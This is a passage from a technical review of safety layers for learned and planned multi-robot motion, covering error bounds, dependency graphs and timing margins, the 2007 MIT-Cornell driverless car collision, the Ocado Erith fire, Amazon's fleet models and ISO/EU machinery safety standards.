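Instead of assuming a value for δ, a designer can try to derive one from data. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, train a neural network to predict the robot's next state from its current state and control. They can measure the network's error at each training point, but they also need to know how large the error might be between those points. They therefore use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the error can change. If every point in a region is within a distance b of a training point, and the largest error at any training point is e, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

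ε = L·b + e.

In their one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so ε is about 0.19.

Their planner is an RRT that stays close to the training data. It accepts a step only if an error of ε would still leave the robot in the region where the limit holds. It also checks that, from anywhere within ε of one planned state, some control would take the robot to the next planned state according to the learned model. The real robot then ends up within ε of that next state, so its errors never accumulate along the path. To rule out collisions at each time step, the planner only has to check that every state within ε of the planned one is collision-free. The movement between time steps would need a separate check.

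L can't be calculated exactly when the true dynamics are unknown, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest changes in a set of samples, using extreme value statistics. They set each estimate high enough to exceed the true constant with 97.5% probability. The method needs three such constants, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.975³, or about 93%. The guarantee covers the whole plan, so the risk doesn't add up from step to step as it does in statistical model predictive shielding. However, these probabilities are strictly valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

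All tests were simulations. In 20 runs, a seven-joint arm moved from below a table to above it without a collision. Its largest tracking error was 0.107, just under the computed limit of 0.111. When the planner ignored the limits of the training data, the arm could not follow its path and hit the table. A quadrotor flew 500 different plans among obstacles, also without a collision. The arm's result depends partly on luck, because the planner checked for collisions around each planned state by testing random configurations, which can miss some.

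A more serious restriction is that the robot must have at least as many controls as state variables. The robots in the head-on example don't qualify, since each has two state variables, position and speed, and only one control. The arm qualifies because its controls are joint speeds and its state is only joint angles. If the state also had to include joint speeds, the arm would have 14 state variables and 7 controls. The simulated quadrotor has six independent controls, whereas an ordinary one has four rotors. The method therefore bounds tracking error mostly for robots whose momentum the designer can ignore.

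### A separate controller for every edge

A planner can also attach a feedback controller to each edge and prove that the robot stays near it. *SAFE-MA-RRT* (Esmaeili and Modares, 2025) does this for a team of robots on a grid, where each edge moves a robot into a neighbouring cell. Before accepting an edge, the planner solves a semidefinite program that uses recorded motion data to find a controller and an ellipsoid of states in which the controller keeps the robot. The ellipsoid must fit inside the edge's two cells and overlap the previous edge's ellipsoid, so that the robot can switch from one controller to the next. A reservation table stops two robots from claiming the same cell at the same time step or swapping cells.

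Esmaeili and Modares tested the planner only in simulation, with two spacecraft crossing a 100 m square that contained seven pieces of debris. The spacecraft never violated their safety limits. With a standard controller on the same paths, one spacecraft violated the limits at 7 of 45 time steps and the other at 3.

The proof applies only to identical robots with linear dynamics, meaning that the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and control. It also requires noise-free data and exact measurements of the whole state. The dynamics of a spacecraft close to its target are approximately linear, but those of a wheeled robot are not, because the direction it moves depends on its heading.

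Under the published switching rule, a spacecraft changes to the next controller once its position is inside the next ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid also limits velocity. A spacecraft whose velocity is outside that limit could therefore switch to a controller whose proof doesn't cover its state. This caused no violations in the simulation, and checking velocity as well would fix it. The execution procedure also assumes both spacecraft advance in step but doesn't make one wait if the other falls behind.

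### Replanning after a shove

Unlike a small tracking error, a sudden displacement, such as when someone bumps into a robot, leaves the robot far from where its stored backup starts, so the layer needs a new backup immediately. Raorane, Puri and Pham (2025), in *SBAMP*, found that RRT* is slow in this situation. In a simulator, they moved a car sideways by 2.25 to 2.75 m just before a planning cycle, with 20 trials for each distance. The planner had to search a larger area to find a way back, and its rate fell below two plans a second as the displacement grew.

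At 1 m/s, the car then travels more than half a metre between plans. If the two robots in the head-on example held their speed for half a second while waiting for a new plan, they would need a gap of 1.50 m, even with their original brakes and perfect sensors.

Between plans, SBAMP uses a simple controller that steers the car towards the last waypoint from RRT*. Raorane and colleagues compare the controller's rate of about 60 commands a second with the two plans a second that they consider the minimum. But unlike a plan, a command does not include a check of the new route for collisions. The controller has no obstacle avoidance, and after a large displacement the direct way back to the waypoint may lead through a wall. They propose adding obstacle avoidance to the controller in future work.

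The SBAMP paper also describes a test on a real RoboRacer, a small research car, which was disturbed by hand 20 times as it drove around an indoor course. It reports a recovery rate of nearly 100%, with failures only after extreme rotations. This is good evidence that the car can get back on course, but a safety layer needs to stop the car first. It should compute the stop from the car's new position, which takes much less time than planning a route, and let RRT* search once the car has slowed down.

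### When one robot runs late

Even if both robots follow their paths exactly, the corridor plan fails if B is late and not fully in the bay when A arrives. In the simulations by Roselli and colleagues, robots about 0.7 m across were on average about 1 m from their scheduled positions on the open map and roughly 3 m in the maze. With errors this large, an engineer can learn little about where the robots will meet from a proof that their scheduled positions are collision-free.

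One remedy is to add a time margin, so that the scheduler treats two robots as colliding if they would occupy the same place within, say, two seconds of each other. Roselli and colleagues found that a two-second margin raised the success rate to 78% on the open map and 41% in the maze, while adding only 4% to 6% to the robots' total scheduled travel time. The margin mattered more in the maze because a late robot there has no room to pass another. On the open map, the controllers could correct many delays by themselves.

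No fixed margin covers every delay. If the schedule allows B to be two seconds late and one of B's wheels jams for three, A can still reach the bay too early.

### Keeping the order instead of the times

A fleet can avoid this problem by ignoring the scheduled times and preserving only the order in which robots pass each place. The usual tool is an action dependency graph. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, describe how it works:

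1. The program splits each robot's path into actions, such as driving to the next cell or turning on the spot.
2. It links each action to the robot's next one, so that every robot performs its own actions in order.
3. Where two robots use the same cell, it adds a link from the action that takes the first robot out to the action that brings the second one in.
4. A robot receives permission to start an action only after the other robots have finished all the actions on which it depends.

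In the corridor, A may drive past the bay only after B reports that it is inside, and B may come out only after A reports that it has passed. If B is late, A waits for as long as the delay lasts, whether that is half a second or an hour with a jammed wheel. *CREST* (2026), which applies dependency graphs to robots that rearrange warehouse shelves, states the general rule that execution is collision-free if the graph has no cycles and all actions happen in an order that follows its links.

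A dependency graph can contain cycles when robots move in a ring. On a grid, four robots around a block can all step clockwise at once. In the graph, each has to wait for the one ahead to leave, so none of them ever moves. *CREST* avoids this by starting from plans that stay collision-free even if a robot is one time step late. In such plans, no robot enters a cell at the moment another leaves it, and their graphs have no cycles.

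With a dependency graph, many kinds of modelling error only make robots wait. Slow acceleration, late messages and badly synchronised clocks delay the report that an action has finished, so the robot waiting for that action starts later. But the graph cannot stop a robot from sliding into a neighbouring cell or running past the last cell it has permission to enter. An unexpected load could cause either. Large vehicles may also sweep through cells beside their path when they turn. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) addresses this in mixed industrial fleets by linking actions whenever the robots could physically interfere with each other, rather than only when they use the same cell.

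Keeping the original order can waste a lot of time. If the plan sends A through a junction before B and A is a minute late, B has to wait even when the junction is empty. Some newer graphs can change the order if the new order creates no cycle. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* uses a neural network to predict when each action will finish, then searches for paths and an order that save time. On seven small real robots, this reduced the total travel time from 111.9 to 94.8 seconds on an open floor and from 207.4 to 193.2 seconds in a layout with narrow passages. There were only ten problems for each layout and the times varied widely, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The network's predictions on these robots were off by 9.3% on average. Wrong predictions make the robots slower but don't make them collide, because the graph still controls when each robot may move.

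If a robot breaks down completely, every robot behind it waits until the system makes a new plan. *Should I Replan?* (2026) describes graphs that keep updating the expected start and finish times of each action, which the system can use to decide when to replan.

*Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) combined this method with a learned policy on eight wheeled robots. The policy generated the paths, and a dependency graph made faster robots wait whenever a slower one still had to pass first. The robots measured 23 by 20 cm and the cells were 30 cm wide, leaving only a few centimetres on each side.

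This works because the policy's paths are available before the robots carry them out. A policy that chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, as in GAMBIT, provides no future actions to put in order, so a team using it still needs stored backups at each step. The graph is more useful when a planner takes over from the policy, for example when dRRT* finds a way out for a group of stuck robots. The group could then follow the joint path in the right order even if some robots were slow.

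### Margins that close every passage

Every remedy that adds a margin leaves the planner less free space or time. When Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues increased δ to allow for communication delays, the car became so cautious near obstacles that more runs timed out. They suggest adjusting δ as the car drives, but the theorem would still require δ to be large enough at every moment.

Time margins have a different limit, because larger ones lengthen schedules and can make them harder to find. In the maze simulated by Roselli and colleagues, increasing the margin from two seconds to five gave most of the available benefit, with a total increase of about a fifth in scheduled travel time. At ten seconds, the increase was between 37% and 57%. On a graph without diagonal moves, the scheduler found a schedule within a minute for 92% of the problems with a ten-second margin. With a 30-second margin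 it did so for only 23%, although they tried this margin only on 13 problems where smaller ones had failed. With diagonal moves, which provide extra routes, it solved every problem at every margin.

Doubling the robots' radius in the scheduler added at most 1.6% to the scheduled travel time. The larger radius helped on the open map when there was no time margin, but it did little for late robots in the maze. When Roselli and colleagues combined a ten-second margin with a radius at least 1.5 times the original, the share of maze problems the scheduler solved without diagonal moves fell from 92% to 69%.

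The corridor has a stricter limit, because if it leaves each robot 1 cm to spare on either side, the planner can add at most 1 cm to the robots' radius. Allowing for a sideways error of 5 cm, the same size as the position error in the head-on example, would make the layer treat the whole corridor as blocked, so neither robot could move even though both physically fit. Driving more slowly might reduce the error to less than 1 cm, and guide rails or a wider corridor would also solve the problem. A longer time margin would not, because making A wait longer for B doesn't widen the bay.

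## Deployed robots: collision reports and safety rules

A robot can follow its path perfectly and still collide if its software is wrong about what else is on the road. This happened on 3 November 2007, when two self-driving cars collided during a race in California. One planned its motion with an RRT in which every branch ended in a stop, so the crash is a rare test of that idea outside the laboratory. The two teams investigated the crash together and published their findings from both cars' logs.

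### Talos and Skynet

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the race on the closed streets of a former air force base. Eleven driverless cars shared the course with human-driven ones for about six hours. A driver in a chase vehicle followed each robot and could pause it by radio.

The collision involved Talos, a Land Rover from MIT, and Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Cornell. They met at a junction where both had to join a one-way road. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, reconstruct the events:

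1. Skynet arrived first, drove about two car lengths into the junction, stopped, and reversed towards the stop line.
2. Talos was waiting behind Skynet's chase vehicle. It found room to drive round the chase vehicle on the left and came up to the stop line.
3. Skynet had moved forward again and stopped. Talos set off to pass it on the left.
4. While Talos was alongside, Skynet started to move at about 1.5 m/s.
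5. Talos turned right to line up with the road ahead, which took it across the front of Skynet, and the cars hit.

The cars had only minor scrapes, and both finished the race.

### A stop that assumed Skynet would stay put

Talos's planner grew a tree of trajectories that the car could physically drive, and every branch ended at a place where the car could stop. If something blocked the chosen trajectory, the car could switch to another branch and make a controlled stop. This is close to the rule that every action must leave a valid backup, and that rule requires a limit on how obstacles can move.

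Talos's software predicted the motion of an obstacle only if it was moving faster than 3 m/s. It marked a no-go region in front of each such obstacle, and the region grew with the obstacle's speed. The team set the threshold high because the car's laser scanners detect different parts of a stationary object as the car drives past, which makes walls and parked cars appear to move. Skynet was moving at 1.5 m/s, so the software treated it as a cluster of stationary objects and predicted no path for it.

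Skynet moved forwards and blocked Talos's tree of planned paths 550 milliseconds before the impact, when Talos was travelling at about 2 m/s. Talos spent the first 150 milliseconds replanning and took no evasive action. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 400 milliseconds to stop from that speed, which was all the time Talos had left. It was still moving at 1.5 m/s when it hit Skynet. Even if Talos had stopped in time, it would have been in front of Skynet, which was still driving forwards.

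The emergency manoeuvre was also badly suited to the situation. When the planner found no safe trajectory, it braked as hard as possible while steering along the last feasible path, which turned right, towards Skynet. The road to the left was open, but reaching it meant crossing a lane boundary, which the planner did not allow. Fletcher and colleagues recommend relaxing lane limits in an emergency, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane.

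Talos was beside Skynet only because of an error in its map-building software. A routine for smoothing over the strip between adjacent lanes continued past the point where two lanes merged into one, which made the lane 3 m wider on the left than it should have been. Without the error, Talos would have queued behind the chase vehicle. The software normally also kept a gap behind other vehicles, but it did not do this for anything inside a junction, where the designers expected signposts and traffic islands.

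### Skynet's part in the collision

Skynet searched a grid with A* rather than sampling randomly, then smoothed the path with an optimiser. Its map of the lane joined GPS points with straight lines, which cut off part of the bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space. With so little room left, small variations in the laser data were enough to make the path look blocked, and Skynet braked each time.

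Then the software detected an obstacle that did not exist. It removed the false obstacle after about two seconds, but by then Skynet had switched to a recovery mode for blocked roads. In this mode it reversed, then ignored small obstacles, and then ignored the lane boundaries too. It still found no way forward and started a wait timer. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the data made the path look clear, and Skynet drove on.

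Skynet's planner did not account for Talos because Talos was outside the lane marked on Skynet's map. Skynet's side sensors could not measure velocity, and its front sensors began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only a second before the collision. By then, Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

When Skynet got stuck, its recovery mode removed constraints one at a time until some path became acceptable. Getting stuck is also the most common failure of the safety layers in the robot experiments, but removing constraints in a safety layer would let a robot that is stuck but safe start moving without protection.

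### The same fault in other incidents

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between robots during the race, five of which involved Talos. Two of those five were with Caroline, another team's car. In the first, Caroline turned left across Talos's path. Talos's software tracked Caroline as a moving object and projected its path, and Talos made an emergency stop without a collision.

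About an hour later, the two cars met again in an open area. Caroline stood still, then drove slowly towards Talos, whose software took it for a stationary obstacle. With a fence on its left, Talos kept adjusting its path to squeeze between the fence and Caroline. The planned tree was cut off just before the collision, and Talos braked too late. Near the end of the race, Talos turned in front of a car called Ben, which stopped in time. Ben had been creeping forward, but Talos had again treated the other car as stationary.

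Comparing the two meetings with Caroline is more informative than studying any single crash. The planner and its stopping rule were the same both times, and the outcome depended on whether the software had recognised that the other car was moving.

A more cautious rule would have been hard to use in practice. If the software classifies everything below 3 m/s as stationary, a sound safety layer has to allow for every "stationary" object moving at up to 3 m/s. Suppose Talos takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. An object classified as stationary could move 1.5 m in that time, so Talos would need 1.5 m of clearance on each side. A car about 2 m wide would then need barriers to be at least about 5 m apart to drive between them, which is wider than most traffic lanes.

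Recognising vehicles directly would avoid this, but MIT had given it up a few months before the race. In a trial, the software briefly lost track of another car and then treated it as a new arrival, so Talos drove into the junction out of turn. After the race, the investigators ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings. It found Skynet in only a fraction of the frames and also reported vehicles that were not there.

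Neither car had a learned controller, so the crash doesn't show how a planner and a learned policy work together. The cars also planned separately and exchanged no messages. In a system such as GAMBIT, where each robot's next move must be compatible with the stored stops of the others, Skynet could not have set off into space Talos had reserved. The lesson applies more directly to people, vehicles and objects outside the joint plan, which the safety layer can detect only through its sensors.

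### The fire at Erith

In a warehouse, one operator usually controls all the robots, so a central planner can compare their routes, but collisions still happen. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, London, where robots collect groceries for the online supermarket Ocado. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision of three robots and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid they drive on. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended. It took them more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

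Early accounts of the cause differed. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) repeated reports that two robots had collided and noted that the fire brigade called the cause unclear. Ocado's count of three robots is the better evidence. People sometimes mention this fire together with the one that destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019, which did not start with a collision. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, traces the Andover fire to a faulty battery charging unit that set fire to a robot's plastic lid.

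Ocado's statement gives no reason for the collision at Erith. The planner may have sent two robots to the same place, or a robot may have failed to stop where planned. A late message or a broken wheel could also have caused it. Better path checks would help with a planning error but not with a broken wheel. The statement also doesn't report how far the robots normally drive between collisions, so outsiders can't calculate a collision rate from it.

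### What runs beneath Amazon's learned models

Amazon has published more about its learned fleet models than about how it keeps its robots from colliding. In mid-2025, the company announced that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities. It also introduced DeepFleet, a family of models trained on the fleet's movements, and expected it to improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that DeepFleet can help assign tasks and route robots around likely congestion.

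Amazon Robotics' paper *DeepFleet* (2025) compares four model designs for predicting how warehouse robots move. The most accurate one overall uses data on a robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots, to predict its next action, such as driving forward, turning or waiting. It was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. The researchers tested it by having it predict a minute of traffic on warehouse floors that were not in its training data. Its estimate of how much robots delay one another was off by 3.4%, but its predicted paths were on average 8.7 m from the real ones. This accuracy may be enough for forecasting congestion, but not for determining whether two robots will touch.

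The simulation therefore has a fixed rule underneath the model. The robots act one after another, and each must reserve the places it will drive through. If another robot has already reserved one of them, the robot waits. Early learned policies for grid worlds used the same kind of shield, with the same drawbacks.

In another of the paper's four designs, when two robots compete for a cell, the one with the more confident prediction gets it, "mirroring live controller arbitration". Amazon's live warehouse system evidently has some way of settling such conflicts, but the paper does not describe how that system reserves space or what happens when a robot overruns its reservation. It also reports no collisions or near misses.

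An earlier Amazon Science article, *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, explains that the path planner then in use planned each robot's route separately and ignored interactions with other robots, because planning all the trajectories together would have taken too long. Something else must therefore have kept the robots apart. Supply Chain Dive describes a research method between these two approaches, in which the planner makes routes collision-free only for a limited time and then replans, since new assignments will change the routes anyway.

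Amazon's safety measures vary by robot. According to Amazon's description of Proteus, the company's older robots work in fenced areas and follow floor markers along paths set by a central controller. Proteus, a newer robot, works without fences and stops when a cart, a person or another robot comes too close. Hercules, which carries shelves, takes its overall direction from central software, but Amazon says it also has a forward-facing 3D camera to tell people, shelves and other robots apart. In Automated Warehouse's *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus AMR*, a speaker named Enright says that diverse and redundant sensors allow "certain guarantees on vehicle behavior". Outsiders can't judge such a guarantee without knowing which speeds, floors and sensor errors it covers.

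Other companies also put learned software above conventional planning. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a method developed with the warehouse technology firm Symbotic. A learned model sets the robots' priority order, and a conventional planning algorithm then gives them their instructions. A bad order delays the robots but need not cause a collision, as long as the planner always checks their paths against one another.

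Learned software is also handling more of the interaction with staff. In June 2026, Amazon unveiled a warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). A robot that misunderstands an instruction might go to the wrong aisle, and the safety of people along the way then depends on protections that work even when the robot has misunderstood.

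### Run-time assurance: which parts need to be trusted

Rules for safety equipment already cover software that nobody can fully verify. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft, describes run-time assurance, which combines a monitor and a fallback in the same way as the Simplex architecture. The standard requires strong evidence about the monitor, the recovery function that takes over and the switch between them, but much less about the complex function they guard. It also requires checks on the data that the monitor receives.

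A randomised planner on an ordinary computer could be part of the complex function, alongside the learned controller. Qualifying it as the recovery function would be much harder because it might not find a path in time. It could still propose backups from the untrusted side, but the trusted side would have to check each one, store it and execute it when needed. The checker could be fairly small for robots on a flat floor, but for arms it would need a trustworthy geometric model of every link and of whatever the gripper is holding.

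The requirement to check the monitor's data matters at least as much as the choice of planner. Even a flawless monitor would have allowed the turn in front of Skynet if it had used Talos's obstacle list. F3269 does not directly govern warehouse robots, but engineers can borrow its architecture.

### ISO 10218: protecting people, not robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is meant to protect people. Its first part covers industrial robots and its second covers the installations around them. If two arms work inside a locked fence and can't throw anything over it, a collision between them may be expensive but injures nobody. The fence and its gate switch are then the safety equipment. Because nobody's safety depends on the planner that keeps the arms apart, it doesn't have to meet the same standard and can be an RRT* running on an ordinary computer.

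This changes when people enter the robot's space. One method in the standard is to monitor the distance to the nearest person and stop the robot before they can touch. The required distance is the sum of how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in that time, and allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it. In the earlier example of a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the two travel distances came to 1.31 m. If the allowances add 0.2 m, the robot must begin to stop when the person is about 1.5 m away.

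A randomised planner could reduce the number of stops by choosing a route that rarely brings the robot close enough to a person to trigger one. But deciding whether to stop takes only a distance, a speed and some addition, so there is little reason to use a search for it. The standard also limits the robot's speed to 250 mm/s when a person controls it manually in reduced-speed mode, whatever the planner has calculated.

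Most warehouse vehicles fall under a different standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, which likewise relies on detecting people and stopping.

### ISO 13849: how reliable the stop has to be

ISO 13849 grades the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping the robot when someone opens a gate. Each of its five performance levels covers a range of average rates of dangerous failure. The last column converts the upper limit of each range into dangerous failures per year for a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously.

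| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Most failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 876 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 9 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

A dangerous failure here means one that would keep the safety function from working when needed. It causes an accident only if someone is in the way before the system detects the fault. Many safety functions of industrial robots must reach performance level d, typically with a design in which no single fault disables the function.

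An ordinary computer with one processor and one power supply does not tolerate faults in this way, and its operating system may delay a program at a critical moment. The planner's randomness is a smaller problem, because an engineer can fix the starting value of the random number generator and get the same samples every time. It is harder to guarantee that the search will finish in time, or that the thousands of lines of code in a general-purpose collision library contain no dangerous mistake.

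Testing alone would not show that a planner meets the standard. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. That would take a single robot more than 340 years, though a fleet of 1,000 could do it in about four months. But the failure rates in the standard apply mainly to random hardware failures. For software, the standard sets requirements for how developers specify, write and test it, and a long run without accidents does not replace those requirements. A new version of the planner might also have faults that the old one did not.

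Keeping the planner outside the safety function is again more practical. A designer could run a small checker on a certified two-channel controller and let an ordinary computer propose the trajectories. This design would not have helped Talos, whose main problem was a threshold that worked as its designers intended.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to its text as corrected in July 2023. Manufacturers have to show that hardware or software faults do not lead to dangerous situations, usually by following standards such as those from ISO. The regulation doesn't approve or forbid particular algorithms.

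The regulation treats learned safety functions more strictly than others. An independent body has to assess any component that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving" behaviour through machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a neural network that stops changing after training. A designer can avoid the question by giving the learned controller no safety function, which is the purpose of putting a safety layer around it. An RRT* planner draws random samples but doesn't learn, so this clause would not apply to it. It would still have to meet the general requirements on faults if people's safety depended on it.

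The regulation requires self-driving mobile machines to work in an enclosed area, use devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. Amazon's fenced robots and Proteus roughly correspond to these two options. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data about their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep it for a year. This data could make a collision like the one at Erith easier to investigate. But it is meant for the authorities, who can request it to check compliance, so the public may learn no more than it does now.

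### Why separate stops and speed limits remain

A separate stop circuit protects against failures that the planner cannot detect in itself. If one computer runs the learned controller, the planner and the safety check, a single crash can disable all three. A circuit that cuts motor power and lets spring-loaded brakes close can still work after such a crash. A patent by Paschall, Croyle and colleagues describes one such arrangement for a mobile robot. Sensors monitor a safety zone around the robot, which changes size and shape with the robot's speed, and propulsion stops if anything enters the zone.

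Commercial robots combine such a stop with a planner in a fixed order. According to an Omron manual on ManualsLib, its mobile robot waits at least two seconds after coming to a complete stop. If the obstacle is still there, the robot tries to plan a path around it, then looks for a different route, and finally waits for a person. An independent safety system also reports when the robot drives too fast. The planner only has to get a stationary robot moving again, so an RRT* planner without a safety rating could do this if the independent system still stopped the robot whenever something got too close.

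Speed limits help even when nobody knows whether the planner had an outdated map, missed a collision between two test points or received a bad action from the learned controller. A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.6 m to stop from 1 m/s, but only about 6 cm from 0.25 m/s. A collision at the lower speed also has one-sixteenth of the energy.

A separate stop can also fail to prevent a collision. The chase driver paused Talos by radio only 400 milliseconds before it collided, which was too late. The manufacturer MiR warns in its *General safety precautions* that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors on one of its mobile robots, and that they detect only objects that cross a single plane. The robot cannot reliably detect the forks of a forklift truck and may drive into them. Its cameras might detect the forks but are not safety-rated, so MiR tells customers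 not to leave empty forklifts where the robot works.
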